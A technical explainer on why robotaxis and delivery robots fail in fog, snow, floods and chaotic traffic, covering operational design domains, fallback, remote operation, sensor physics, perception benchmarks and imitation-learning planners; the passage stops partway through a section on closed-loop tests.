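# How autonomous vehicles and delivery robots fail in degraded or chaotic urban conditions

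## How driverless vehicles work and what limits their use

A driverless vehicle does all of its own driving, within limits that its developer sets in advance. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it the automated driving system (ADS). The limits cover road type, speed, weather, light, traffic and similar conditions. Cities regularly produce conditions at or beyond these limits, such as flooded streets, traffic signals without power, or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

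Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A recall is a manufacturer's formal process for fixing a safety defect, which for an ADS usually means a software update. Waymo carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, and since November only on surface streets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state data to put its California total for September at 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according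 to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). With 4,488 vehicles one month before the end of the year, Waymo looks very unlikely to reach its 2026 target.

Waymo's nearest counterpart is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. In August 2026, Baidu (2026) claimed operations in 28 cities and more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres. *Baidu Aktie*, an article on an investor site, reports 30 cities in October and about 34 million driverless kilometres for the third quarter. Distances do not convert into a number of vehicles, so these figures cannot be compared directly with Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* names Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as the other main American competitors.

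Sidewalk delivery robots use much of the same technology as robotaxis, but most travel between walking pace and the speed of a slow cyclist. They weigh from tens of kilograms to a little over a hundred, while a robotaxi weighs two tonnes or more. Remote staff usually supervise the robots more closely than robotaxis, and take over the steering of some robots at difficult crossings.

### One approach to a junction

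Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 50 km/h towards a junction with traffic lights, where it has to turn right. A cyclist is riding ahead of it near the kerb, and a parked van hides part of the pedestrian crossing.

Three kinds of sensor supply the raw data. Cameras record colour and shape, including the colour of traffic signals. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces around the car by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures the distance and relative speed of objects. The car also carries a detailed map, surveyed beforehand by the developer, that shows lane edges, stop lines and which signal governs each lane. The automated driving system (ADS) matches lidar or camera data to this map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite navigation alone would allow.

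Perception turns all this into an estimate of the road, the objects on it and their motion. It might place a cyclist 12 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction then assigns a probability to each of several things the cyclist might do, such as ride straight on or turn. The planner compares possible paths and speeds for the taxi, discards those that break a traffic rule or pass too close to a predicted path, and picks the best of the rest. Here the taxi would probably slow down, let the cyclist clear the junction and creep past the van. Control converts the chosen path into steering angle, braking and acceleration. This cycle repeats many times a second. A data link over the mobile network sends the car updates on closed roads and carries requests for help to the operator's staff, but the car does not need the link to steer or brake.

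Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs together. Brettin, Salem and colleagues point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) that such a network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly, so the sequence remains a fair guide to where things go wrong. Errors in one step also affect the steps after it. If perception misses a pedestrian behind the van, the planner will compute a path through a crossing that it treats as empty. An outdated map can also cause errors. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes how, after a sudden change to a road, the prepared map no longer matches what the sensors detect.

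California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses driverless vehicles in that state. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out a "dynamic driving task" that includes steering, accelerating and braking; detecting, classifying and responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and signalling with lights or horn. The task excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints.

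### The operational design domain and the levels of automation

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It defines the operational design domain (ODD), in a passage Brettin and colleagues quote, as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A robotaxi's ODD might specify surface streets inside a marked area, speeds up to 70 km/h, day and night operation, rain up to a stated intensity and no snow.

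An ODD therefore describes the conditions the designers intended the car to handle, which may be wider or narrower than those it can actually handle. The developer's evidence of safety covers only the ODD. *Setting AI in context* (2022) states that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside it. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires any company other than a heavy-truck maker to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it may apply to deploy.

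SAE's six levels of automation describe how driving is divided between the human and the system. They run from Level 0 (no driving automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a human remains the driver. At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving within its ODD, but a human must be ready to take over. *Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's association, gives the example of a snowstorm, in which a Level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving. A Level 4 system has to deal with the snowstorm itself. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits. Today's robotaxis are Level 4.

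The Level 4 system carries this burden because a safety plan cannot rely on the passenger. The California DMV defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it and enter a destination but does not monitor it. That person may be asleep or may never have learned to drive.

The levels describe roles, though, not how well the driver or the system performs them. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a Level 4 car that fails in a snowstorm does not become a Level 3 car, because its design still assigns it the job it failed to do.

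### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is the system's response when it fails or leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Its goal is a minimal risk condition, which SAE and the California DMV both define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives pulling over as the ordinary example and stopping in the vehicle's path as the example for severe cases.

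A vehicle can begin its fallback by limiting what it does instead of stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which the vehicle monitors its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle, and attempts less as it nears a limit, for example by driving more slowly. A car may still be able to reach a side street after losing one sensor, but not after losing all of them.

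There is disagreement over whether a stop in a live traffic lane should be called a "minimal risk" condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the automated driving system (ADS) can manage in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a properly working ADS should manage, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable condition may still be a stop in the lane, but the ADS has failed because the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder.

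The argument for the split is that without it, the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can achieve. Every system that can stop would then achieve it, and Level 4 would no longer be distinct from Level 3. One drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that the split requires a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and it is hard to say which side a brake actuator falls on. Even so, the expected condition is more useful for judging incidents, because an operator can truthfully report that a car "reached a minimal risk condition" even when the car was blocking a fire engine.

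Brettin and colleagues argue that the safety of a stop depends on where and how the vehicle stops, so a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings may end in a minimal risk condition and still expose people to unacceptable risk. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, braking this way can be unsafe.

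### Remote assistance and remote driving

When a robotaxi encounters a situation it cannot resolve, it can contact a remote human. In remote assistance, that person answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. The California DMV treats these as separate roles and allows a remote assistant to give advice or revised goals, or to alert the system that it needs to fall back, but not to drive.

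If the network connection fails, a car that relies on a remote assistant may have to wait, but its automated driving system (ADS) still controls it. A remotely driven car, however, has no driver until an automatic fallback takes over.

Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, show how an ADS with remote help can fail at road works. The ADS reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides the vehicle through and then hands back control. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS may be unable to carry out a proper fallback because it was not designed for that place. In this "undefined state", as the researchers call it, the car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where the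 vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. The reasoning applies to both remote driving and remote assistance whenever the operator uses them to take a car beyond its ODD.

### Degraded and chaotic conditions

Degraded conditions leave the vehicle with less information or less grip. Fog, snow, standing water, darkness and a lost network all belong here. A short calculation gives an idea of the effect. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes and a friction coefficient *μ* between tyre and road, needs a distance of

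*d = vt + v²/(2μg)*

to stop, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h with a delay of half a second, that comes to about 21 metres on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.7) and about 56 metres on packed snow (*μ* = 0.2). If fog also cuts the range at which perception can detect an obstacle to 25 metres, the car on snow must slow to roughly 32 km/h to stop in time. The planner can make that adjustment only if it has decent estimates of both grip and visibility.

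The usual rules no longer apply in chaotic conditions, such as when a crowd fills the road, cones close a lane that is open on the map, or an officer's hand signal overrides a green light. Even if the sensors work perfectly and the perception system locates every person correctly, the planner can still choose the wrong action because it misinterprets the scene. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision of this sort, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view.

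A power cut, such as the one that stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025, turns off traffic signals and street lamps at the same time and may also disable the mobile network.

### Four ways to fail

The phrase "met conditions beyond its capability", which often appears in incident reports, covers at least four different faults. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A robotaxi carrying one passenger approaches an underpass at night, after a storm has left 40 centimetres of water there, and the vehicle is damaged.

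- *Omitted condition.* The developer's ODD sets limits for rainfall and never mentions standing water. The car has crossed no stated limit, so nothing tells it to stop, and it drives in. The fault lies in the document and in the analysis behind it.
- *Undetected exit.* The ODD excludes standing water, but the surface is smooth and dark and perception reports an ordinary road. The limit was right and had no effect, because the car did not detect that it had crossed it.
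- *Harmful fallback.* The car detects the water and ends the trip by halting in its lane at the bottom of the ramp. A van coming round the bend hits it from behind, or the water rises around the passenger.
- *Mishandling inside the ODD.* The developer considered flooded streets and counted them as inside the limits, on the ground that the car could detect water and avoid it. The car does detect it, misjudges the depth and continues.

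Most of these cases would look much the same in a photograph of the car in the water. Distinguishing them requires the written ODD, which shows what the developer had claimed, and the vehicle's logs, which record the perception system's output and when fallback began. An omitted condition and mishandling are the hardest to tell apart, because an ODD that doesn't mention floods can be read as including or excluding them, and an operator may later maintain that they were always included. One car can also fail twice, as when it detects the water late and then brakes too hard for the traffic behind.

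In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in May 2026, Waymo stated that on higher-speed roads its car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Because the car detects the flooding, the defect is not a perception fault. Which of the other three faults it is depends on what Waymo's ODD specified about flooded roads.

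## Tests of perception in bad weather and unfamiliar scenes

A car's ability to detect that it has left its ODD depends on what its sensors can measure in bad weather and how its trained models interpret those measurements. Researchers have measured the sensors' physical limits in fog chambers and under sprinklers. The trained models are harder to judge, partly because most tests use artificial weather and robotaxi operators keep their models private.

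### How weather affects each sensor

A lidar pulse crosses the air twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. In fog, droplets scatter or absorb some of the light over every metre. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the fraction that survives the round trip to an object at distance *R* as

*T(R) = exp(−2 ∫₀ᴿ α(r) dr)*

where *α* is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light per metre. In uniform fog this becomes exp(−2*αR*).

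Weather reports give visibility instead of *α*. Visibility *V* is roughly the distance at which a dark object has only 5% of its contrast against the sky. Contrast falls as exp(−*αV*), and exp(−3) is about 5%, so *α* is about 3/*V*. At 50 metres visibility, *α* is 0.06 per metre. A pulse returning from an object 50 metres away then has about exp(−6), or 0.25%, of the energy it would have in clear air. From 25 metres it has exp(−3), or 5%. Echoes also weaken with the square of distance in any weather, so in this fog the echo from 50 metres is about 80 times weaker than the echo from 25 metres. Eye-safety rules limit how far manufacturers can raise the laser's power to compensate.

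A camera does better by day, because light from the object crosses the fog only once. In the same fog, an object 25 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. At night the camera loses much of this advantage, because the headlights' light must first cross the fog to reach the object, and the fog scatters some of it straight back into the lens.

Fog barely affects radar because a 77 GHz automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, much larger than fog droplets, which measure hundredths of a millimetre or less. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, describes lidar as the sensor most affected by fog and smoke. It reports that lidar-only systems lose track of their own position in dense smoke, while systems that add radar do better. Radar's drawback is its low resolution. A radar with an angular resolution of 1 degree, like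 the one that Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), cannot separate two objects less than about 90 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian beside a parked van may therefore appear as part of the van. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, which helps to tell an overhead sign from a stopped lorry.

Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and sparser than fog droplets. They add scattered stray points to lidar data and block parts of the view. When they stick to a camera lens, they also blur edges and change brightness in the image. Raindrops are close enough in size to radar wavelengths to cause some clutter and signal loss, as Xia, Zhao and colleagues note in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026). Even so, radar works better in rain than cameras or lidar. Spray behind a lorry is harder to handle than steady rain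 because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the traffic and can appear in lidar data as a solid object.

Dirt stays on a lidar after the weather that caused it has passed. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robo3D* that dust and insects clump on the sensor's cover and block some of its beams until someone cleans it.

Droplets also create false echoes. A dense patch of droplets a metre or two from the lidar can return more light than a dark coat 15 metres away, and the sensor then records the fog as the object. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest, on the reasoning that the last is more likely to come from something solid.

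Wet asphalt absorbs or deflects part of each lidar pulse. *Robo3D*, by Kong and colleagues, models this by weakening the ground echoes and deleting any that fall below the sensor's noise level, but it does not estimate water depth, which mattered for the vehicles that drove into floodwater. Smooth water can act as a mirror and send nearly all of the light away from the car, leaving a hole in the lidar data. If an echo does come back from the surface, it gives the height of the water's surface but not of the road underneath, so water 10 centimetres deep can look the same as water 60 centimetres deep. A car could in principle estimate the depth by subtracting the road height stored in its map, provided that the map is accurate and the road has not washed away.

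### Fog chambers and sprinklers

Much of the controlled evidence on fog comes from one 30-metre chamber in Clermont-Ferrand run by Cerema, a French public agency. Nozzles fill it with artificial fog while instruments track visibility.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in fog, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo. A person carried reflective boards away from the sensors on a pole until the boards no longer appeared in the data. With visibility below 40 metres, the maximum viewing distance fell well below 25 metres, even for a board that reflects 90% of the light. Three of the four sensors performed within half a metre of each other, and the oldest did worse. The stopping-distance formula from the previous section, with a half-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.4 for a wet road, gives a maximum speed of about 44 km/h for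 a car that first detects an obstacle at 25 metres. A person in dark clothes reflects far less than 90% of the light, so the safe speed would be lower.

The same team tried adjusting the sensors. Increasing the laser power brought back more points in dense fog but overloaded the detector in clear air or light fog. Ibeo's heavy-duty model, developed for combine harvesters working in dust, showed less clutter than the standard model, but its modified lens and tinted cover shorten its range in clear air. The last echo matched the clear-weather scene better than the strongest echo did, but this made almost no difference to the maximum viewing distance.

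Li and colleagues tested a newer Velodyne sensor in the same chamber, which they filled with fog until visibility was 10 metres. As the fog cleared, they recorded the visibility at which each target reappeared at its true distance. The targets stood between 5 and 27 metres away and included a car, a mannequin, two traffic signs and boards of known reflectivity. The sensor fully detected the traffic signs from 15 metres away when visibility was only 15 metres. One laser point on the darkest board, which reflects 5% of the light, did not reappear until visibility reached 77 metres. The sensor detected the car's number plate before its tyres and windows.

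Attenuation alone doesn't explain the result for the dark board. At 77 metres visibility, the formula gives an echo from 15 metres about 31% of its clear-air energy. The sensor's stated range is 200 metres for a surface reflecting 80%, which implies roughly 50 metres for one reflecting 5%, so the echo from 15 metres should still have been strong enough to detect. Moisture may have darkened the board, but it is more likely that the fog returned a stronger echo than the board did. The sensor was set to report only the strongest echo, and in thick fog its readings started at distances much shorter than the true one. Detection in fog therefore depends on filtering and echo selection as well as laser power.

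Rain is harder to simulate accurately. Xia and colleagues collected measurements from two European test facilities and found that actual rainfall often differed from the operators' settings. At the CARISSMA outdoor track in Germany, a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31. At Cerema, a setting of 175 produced about 139, and a setting of 17 produced 19. Rainfall also varied within a simulated rain area of only 2.4 by 7.2 metres, which Xia and colleagues measured at 45 points. The two paths they judged most suitable for testing received about 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres an hour.

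These differences probably account for some contradictory findings. Most studies report that lidar detects fewer points on a target as rain gets heavier. In one study that Xia and colleagues review, the count fell and then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, which the researchers attributed to changes in nozzles and drop sizes. In another, echoes weakened between 20 and 40 millimetres an hour but the number of points hardly changed. An ODD that allows "rain up to 50 millimetres an hour" based on a track test may therefore rely on results from much lighter rain.

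The REHEARSE dataset, which *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) extends, combines sensor data from the CARISSMA track with measurements of drop size, wind and visibility. The targets were 10 to 112 metres away. The longer distances matter because a 30-metre chamber is too short to test whether a car can detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop from higher speeds.

### How corruption benchmarks work

A perception test goes beyond measuring a sensor's echoes and checks whether a trained model finds the cars and people in the data. The usual task is object detection, in which the model draws a box around each object and attaches a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one that a human annotator drew. Accepting lower-confidence boxes catches more real objects but also adds false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means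 the model found every object with no false alarms.

Data from real bad weather is scarce, so researchers add simulated fog or snow, at several strengths, to public datasets recorded in good weather. They keep the human-drawn boxes unchanged and run existing models on the altered data. An early example for cameras, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), used 15 types of corruption at five strengths. The paper asks others not to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test how models handle conditions they haven't seen.

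Most later benchmarks build on two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI, recorded in Germany, has 3,712 training frames and 3,769 validation frames. nuScenes has 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. In 2023 Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), they applied these only to the validation data. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists the three resulting benchmarks as KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) offers a similar tool for systems that combine lidar with cameras.

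*Robo3D* covers lidar only. It applies eight corruptions at three strengths each, which turns KITTI's 3,769 validation frames into 90,456. To simulate fog, the software calculates two echoes for each lidar point, a weakened one from the real object and one from the fog. If the fog echo is stronger, the software moves the point to a false position in the fog. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and dims it.

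Kong and colleagues score each model in two ways. The resilience rate is the model's average accuracy at the three corruption strengths divided by its accuracy on clean data. The corruption error is the model's total error at the three strengths divided by that of a fixed baseline model. Suppose detector A scores 80% on clean data and 70%, 60% and 40% as fog thickens, while detector B scores 60% and then 55%, 50% and 40%. Detector A's resilience rate is 71% and detector B's is 81%, yet B never beats A in fog. B's rate is higher only because its clean score is lower. A fair comparison of perception systems therefore needs the accuracy in each condition as well as the ratio.

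Kong and colleagues tested 34 models and found that higher accuracy on clean data did not bring greater resilience. Some of the newest models for labelling individual lidar points were less robust than the older baseline.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses the rain, fog and sunlight corruptions of KITTI-C, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses all 27 corruptions. Scores on these benchmarks are not interchangeable with those from *Robo3D*, which has two test sets also named KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

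### Real fog and what sensor fusion recovers

For *Seeing Through Fog*, Bijelic and colleagues drove about 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They labelled roughly 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres) and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained their detectors only on clear-weather frames and tested them in all four conditions. The table shows average precision (AP) for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

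| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and lidar) | 58.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Late fusion of four sensors | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Adaptive fusion of four sensors | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Lidar's score fell by more than half in dense fog, as expected from the attenuation law, while the camera's score did not fall. Radar scored low partly because the sensor tested reported at most 100 points at a time.

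The table shows that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can perform worse than a single sensor. The late-fusion system merged the four sensors' features just before the final step. In dense fog it scored about 10 points lower than the camera alone, because its training in clear weather had made it rely on the sensors agreeing. The score of AVOD-FPN, an established camera-and-lidar system, fell almost as far as that of lidar alone.

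The adaptive system handles disagreement between the sensors better. It measures the entropy of each small patch of each sensor's data and gives less weight to patches with low entropy, which are nearly uniform and so carry little information. During training, the researchers also switched off whole sensors at random so that the network could not depend on any one. The system lost only 4 points between clear weather and dense fog. However, its lead over the camera alone shrank from about 10 points to 3, so most of its performance in dense fog may come from the camera. One of its four sensors was a gated camera, which sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, so that it skips the glare from nearby droplets. The system's results may not carry over to a car without one.

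The camera's score in the table rises in fog, even though fog does not make images clearer. Bijelic and colleagues note that scenes differ between weather conditions. On icy roads, for example, there may be fewer vehicles or larger gaps between them, so fewer cars are hidden behind others. If the foggy scenes were easier, the table understates how much fog harmed every detector. A fairer test would compare the same street and traffic with and without fog, which is possible in a fog chamber but almost never on a public road.

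Weather labels are also crude, since a single score for "snow" could average frames with a perfect view and frames with none. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 driving sequences in K-Radar, which have camera, lidar and 4D radar data, by how much the camera can see. The image is entirely clear in 21 sequences and entirely covered by rain, snow or fog in 9. The other 28 are a mixture.

### Two puzzling results from snow

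The results of recent tests on real snow appear to conflict. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports very large losses for detectors trained on clear KITTI data. Across four sets of results on real Canadian snow, these detectors scored between 6.8 and 18.4 for cars, while detectors trained on Canadian snow scored between 47.9 and 56.9. For pedestrians, the ranges were 11.2 to 21.4 and 41.6 to 49.8, respectively.

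The lidar changed between training and testing, as well as the weather. KITTI's has 64 beams and the Canadian dataset's has 32. Beam count can't be the whole explanation, because detectors trained on nuScenes, whose lidar also has 32 beams, scored just as badly for cars (5.9 to 16.4). But the roads, the cars and how the sensors were mounted also differ. Detectors trained on a mixture of clear KITTI data and Canadian snow scored 11 to 16 points lower for cars than those trained on the snow alone. Unless the mixture contained less snow data, this suggests that part of the gap comes from differences in place and sensor.

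Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that the average precision (AP) of five lidar detectors rose as snowfall got heavier, both on the same Canadian data and on a new dataset from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The Michigan dataset has 4,100 labelled frames and 30,104 labelled cars. They measured snowfall by counting the lidar points that came from flakes, which made up as much as 28% of a frame in Michigan.

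When Yang and Bos filtered the falling flakes out of the Michigan data, AP improved by 6.7% on average and the upward trend remained, so the flakes themselves were not helping detection. Filtering made almost no difference on the Canadian data. The number of lidar points on each car, however, rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.82 in Michigan and 0.73 in Canada. Clean car paint acts partly as a mirror and deflects pulses that strike it at a shallow angle. A layer of snow scatters the light in all directions, so more of it returns to the sensor, and it also makes the car bigger. Yang and Bos support this explanation with a separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles.

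The two results are compatible. Detectors can do badly when first used in snow, and within a snowy dataset, the cars that are easiest to see can still appear in the heaviest snowfall. Neither result is reassuring about pedestrians, who don't gather a thick layer of snow while walking. Yang and Bos tested only cars and list pedestrians as future work. They also mention an earlier study that reported drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection under heavy snow, but object that it pooled four datasets with different lidars.

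The evidence base is also small. According to *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), the Canadian data used in both studies comes from 75 sequences and a little over 20 kilometres of driving, recorded on three days in and around Waterloo, Ontario.

### Does simulated weather predict real losses?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that do well on artificially corrupted camera images also do well on real images taken in poor conditions. They used models trained on clear images to label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. They ran each model on artificially corrupted images and on ACDC, a set of 4,006 real street images divided evenly among night, fog, rain and snow, according to *ICM* (2026).

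Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the correlation with real conditions was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificially changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost, which the software makes by laying a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. That seems right for choosing between models but too optimistic for setting an operating limit, because a correlation only shows whether two tests rank models in a similar order. If every model lost 5 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation could still be perfect. The frost result also suggests that some of the agreement comes from good models doing well in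 all conditions, not from the software imitating the weather faithfully. To measure how much accuracy a car loses at 50 metres visibility, a developer needs real fog, or at least a fog chamber.

Simulated weather can also favour one sensor over another. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, rain and fog affect the cameras but not the lidar or radar. Its researchers added a weather model for lidar but left the radar unaffected, because they knew of no validated model of how weather degrades radar. This is reasonable, since real radar holds up well in bad weather. But if a study adds such a radar and reports better detection in fog, the improvement is partly a result of assuming that fog doesn't affect radar.

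### Unfamiliar objects

Bad weather changes how known objects look, while an unfamiliar scene contains objects the model was never trained to classify, such as a sofa in the road or a collapsed scaffold. Standard detection benchmarks barely test for unfamiliar objects because they score only a fixed list of classes, ten in the case of nuScenes. Yang and Bos dropped every class except cars from their Michigan data because the others appeared too rarely. A detector could score 100 on such a test while missing every fallen tree. Separate benchmarks measure how well a model detects objects outside its classes, and some detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar input to the rest of the system while the car is driving.

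Lidar offers some protection against objects the model can't classify, such as a sofa, because they still reflect laser pulses. The planner can treat any solid cluster of points as an obstacle. In heavy rain or spray, though, the same rule makes the car brake for droplets, so developers filter out the weak, scattered points typical of weather. Small, dark or distant objects also produce such points, so a filter strict enough to stop false braking in spray may remove some of the points from a real obstacle.

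### What public models show about robotaxis

Public test results probably understate what a commercial robotaxi can do. Many of the models above were trained on a few thousand frames and process each frame separately. An operator can use far more training data and more sensors, and its system can track objects over time. Outsiders cannot run these companies' perception models on a fog dataset, so the 25 points that lidar scored in dense fog are not a reliable estimate of how Waymo or Apollo Go would perform.

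Findings about the physics carry over much better, because light from any lidar has to pass through the fog twice, and a better laser, detector or filter doesn't change how much of it the droplets remove. Findings about how fusion systems are designed also carry over to some extent. Any network that has learned to expect its sensors to agree is at risk when fog disables one of them, although an operator that trains on plenty of foggy data may have dealt with that.

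AP is also a poor measure of danger. It gives a missed car far away in another lane the same weight as one straight ahead, and it scores each frame separately, although a detector that misses a car in one frame may find it in the next, a tenth of a second later. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.03%. Misses in fog are unlikely to be independent, because the fog and the pedestrian's dark coat are there in every frame. A detector that misses someone once is likely to keep missing them until the car gets closer. If the misses always coincided, the chance of five in a row would be 20%, over 600 times higher. Frame-by-frame scores can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer would need recordings of whole approaches in real fog to find out which is more realistic.

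## Simulator tests of planning in unfamiliar traffic

A planner can receive accurate data about the road and still choose a dangerous path. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a trained planner that makes no perception errors because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. PlanT scored 100 out of 100 at a simulated construction site. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, it scored 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when there were cones, whether or not something blocked the way.

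Most planners of this kind learn by imitation. Developers record an expert driver, either a human or a program inside the simulator, and train a neural network to reproduce the expert's choices. This training gives the network little guidance for situations that the expert rarely or never met.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a planner that imitates an expert driver makes *T* choices during a trip and, in situations like those in the recordings, departs from the expert with probability *e*. If errors had no lasting effect, the trip would contain *eT* errors on average. But a steering error moves the car, and may put it closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. The training data don't cover that position, so another error becomes more likely.

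In the worst case the planner never recovers from its first error, and every step from then on costs one unit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the calculation. The first error falls on step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1), and *T* − *t* + 1 steps then remain, including that one. The expected cost is

*eT + e(1 − e)(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1)*

This sum has *T* terms, each at most *eT*, so it cannot exceed *eT*². It also cannot exceed *T*, because each step adds at most one unit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the *eT*² limit to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell and cite problems in which the total grows that fast.

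For example, a planner that makes ten choices a second and errs once in a thousand will average 0.1 errors over 10 seconds if it always recovers at once. If it never recovers, it will spend an average of 4.9 of its 100 steps off course. Over 20 seconds, the averages rise to 0.2 errors and 18.8 steps, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off course for a planner that never recovers.

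Real drivers can often recover from a mistake, for example by steering back after drifting towards the kerb. Ross and colleagues prove that the cost grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert could undo any mistake within a few steps and the planner's error rate stays low in the situations its own driving leads to. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to lower that error rate. The planner drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the planner and repeat. DAgger helps much less with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as driving into a flooded underpass. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, access to an expert during training brings no improvement over plain imitation.

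### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, the planner receives a recorded drive and proposes a path, which researchers compare with the path the human driver took. The planner's proposals don't change the recording, so errors cannot compound. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the planner directs, and each action changes what the planner encounters next.

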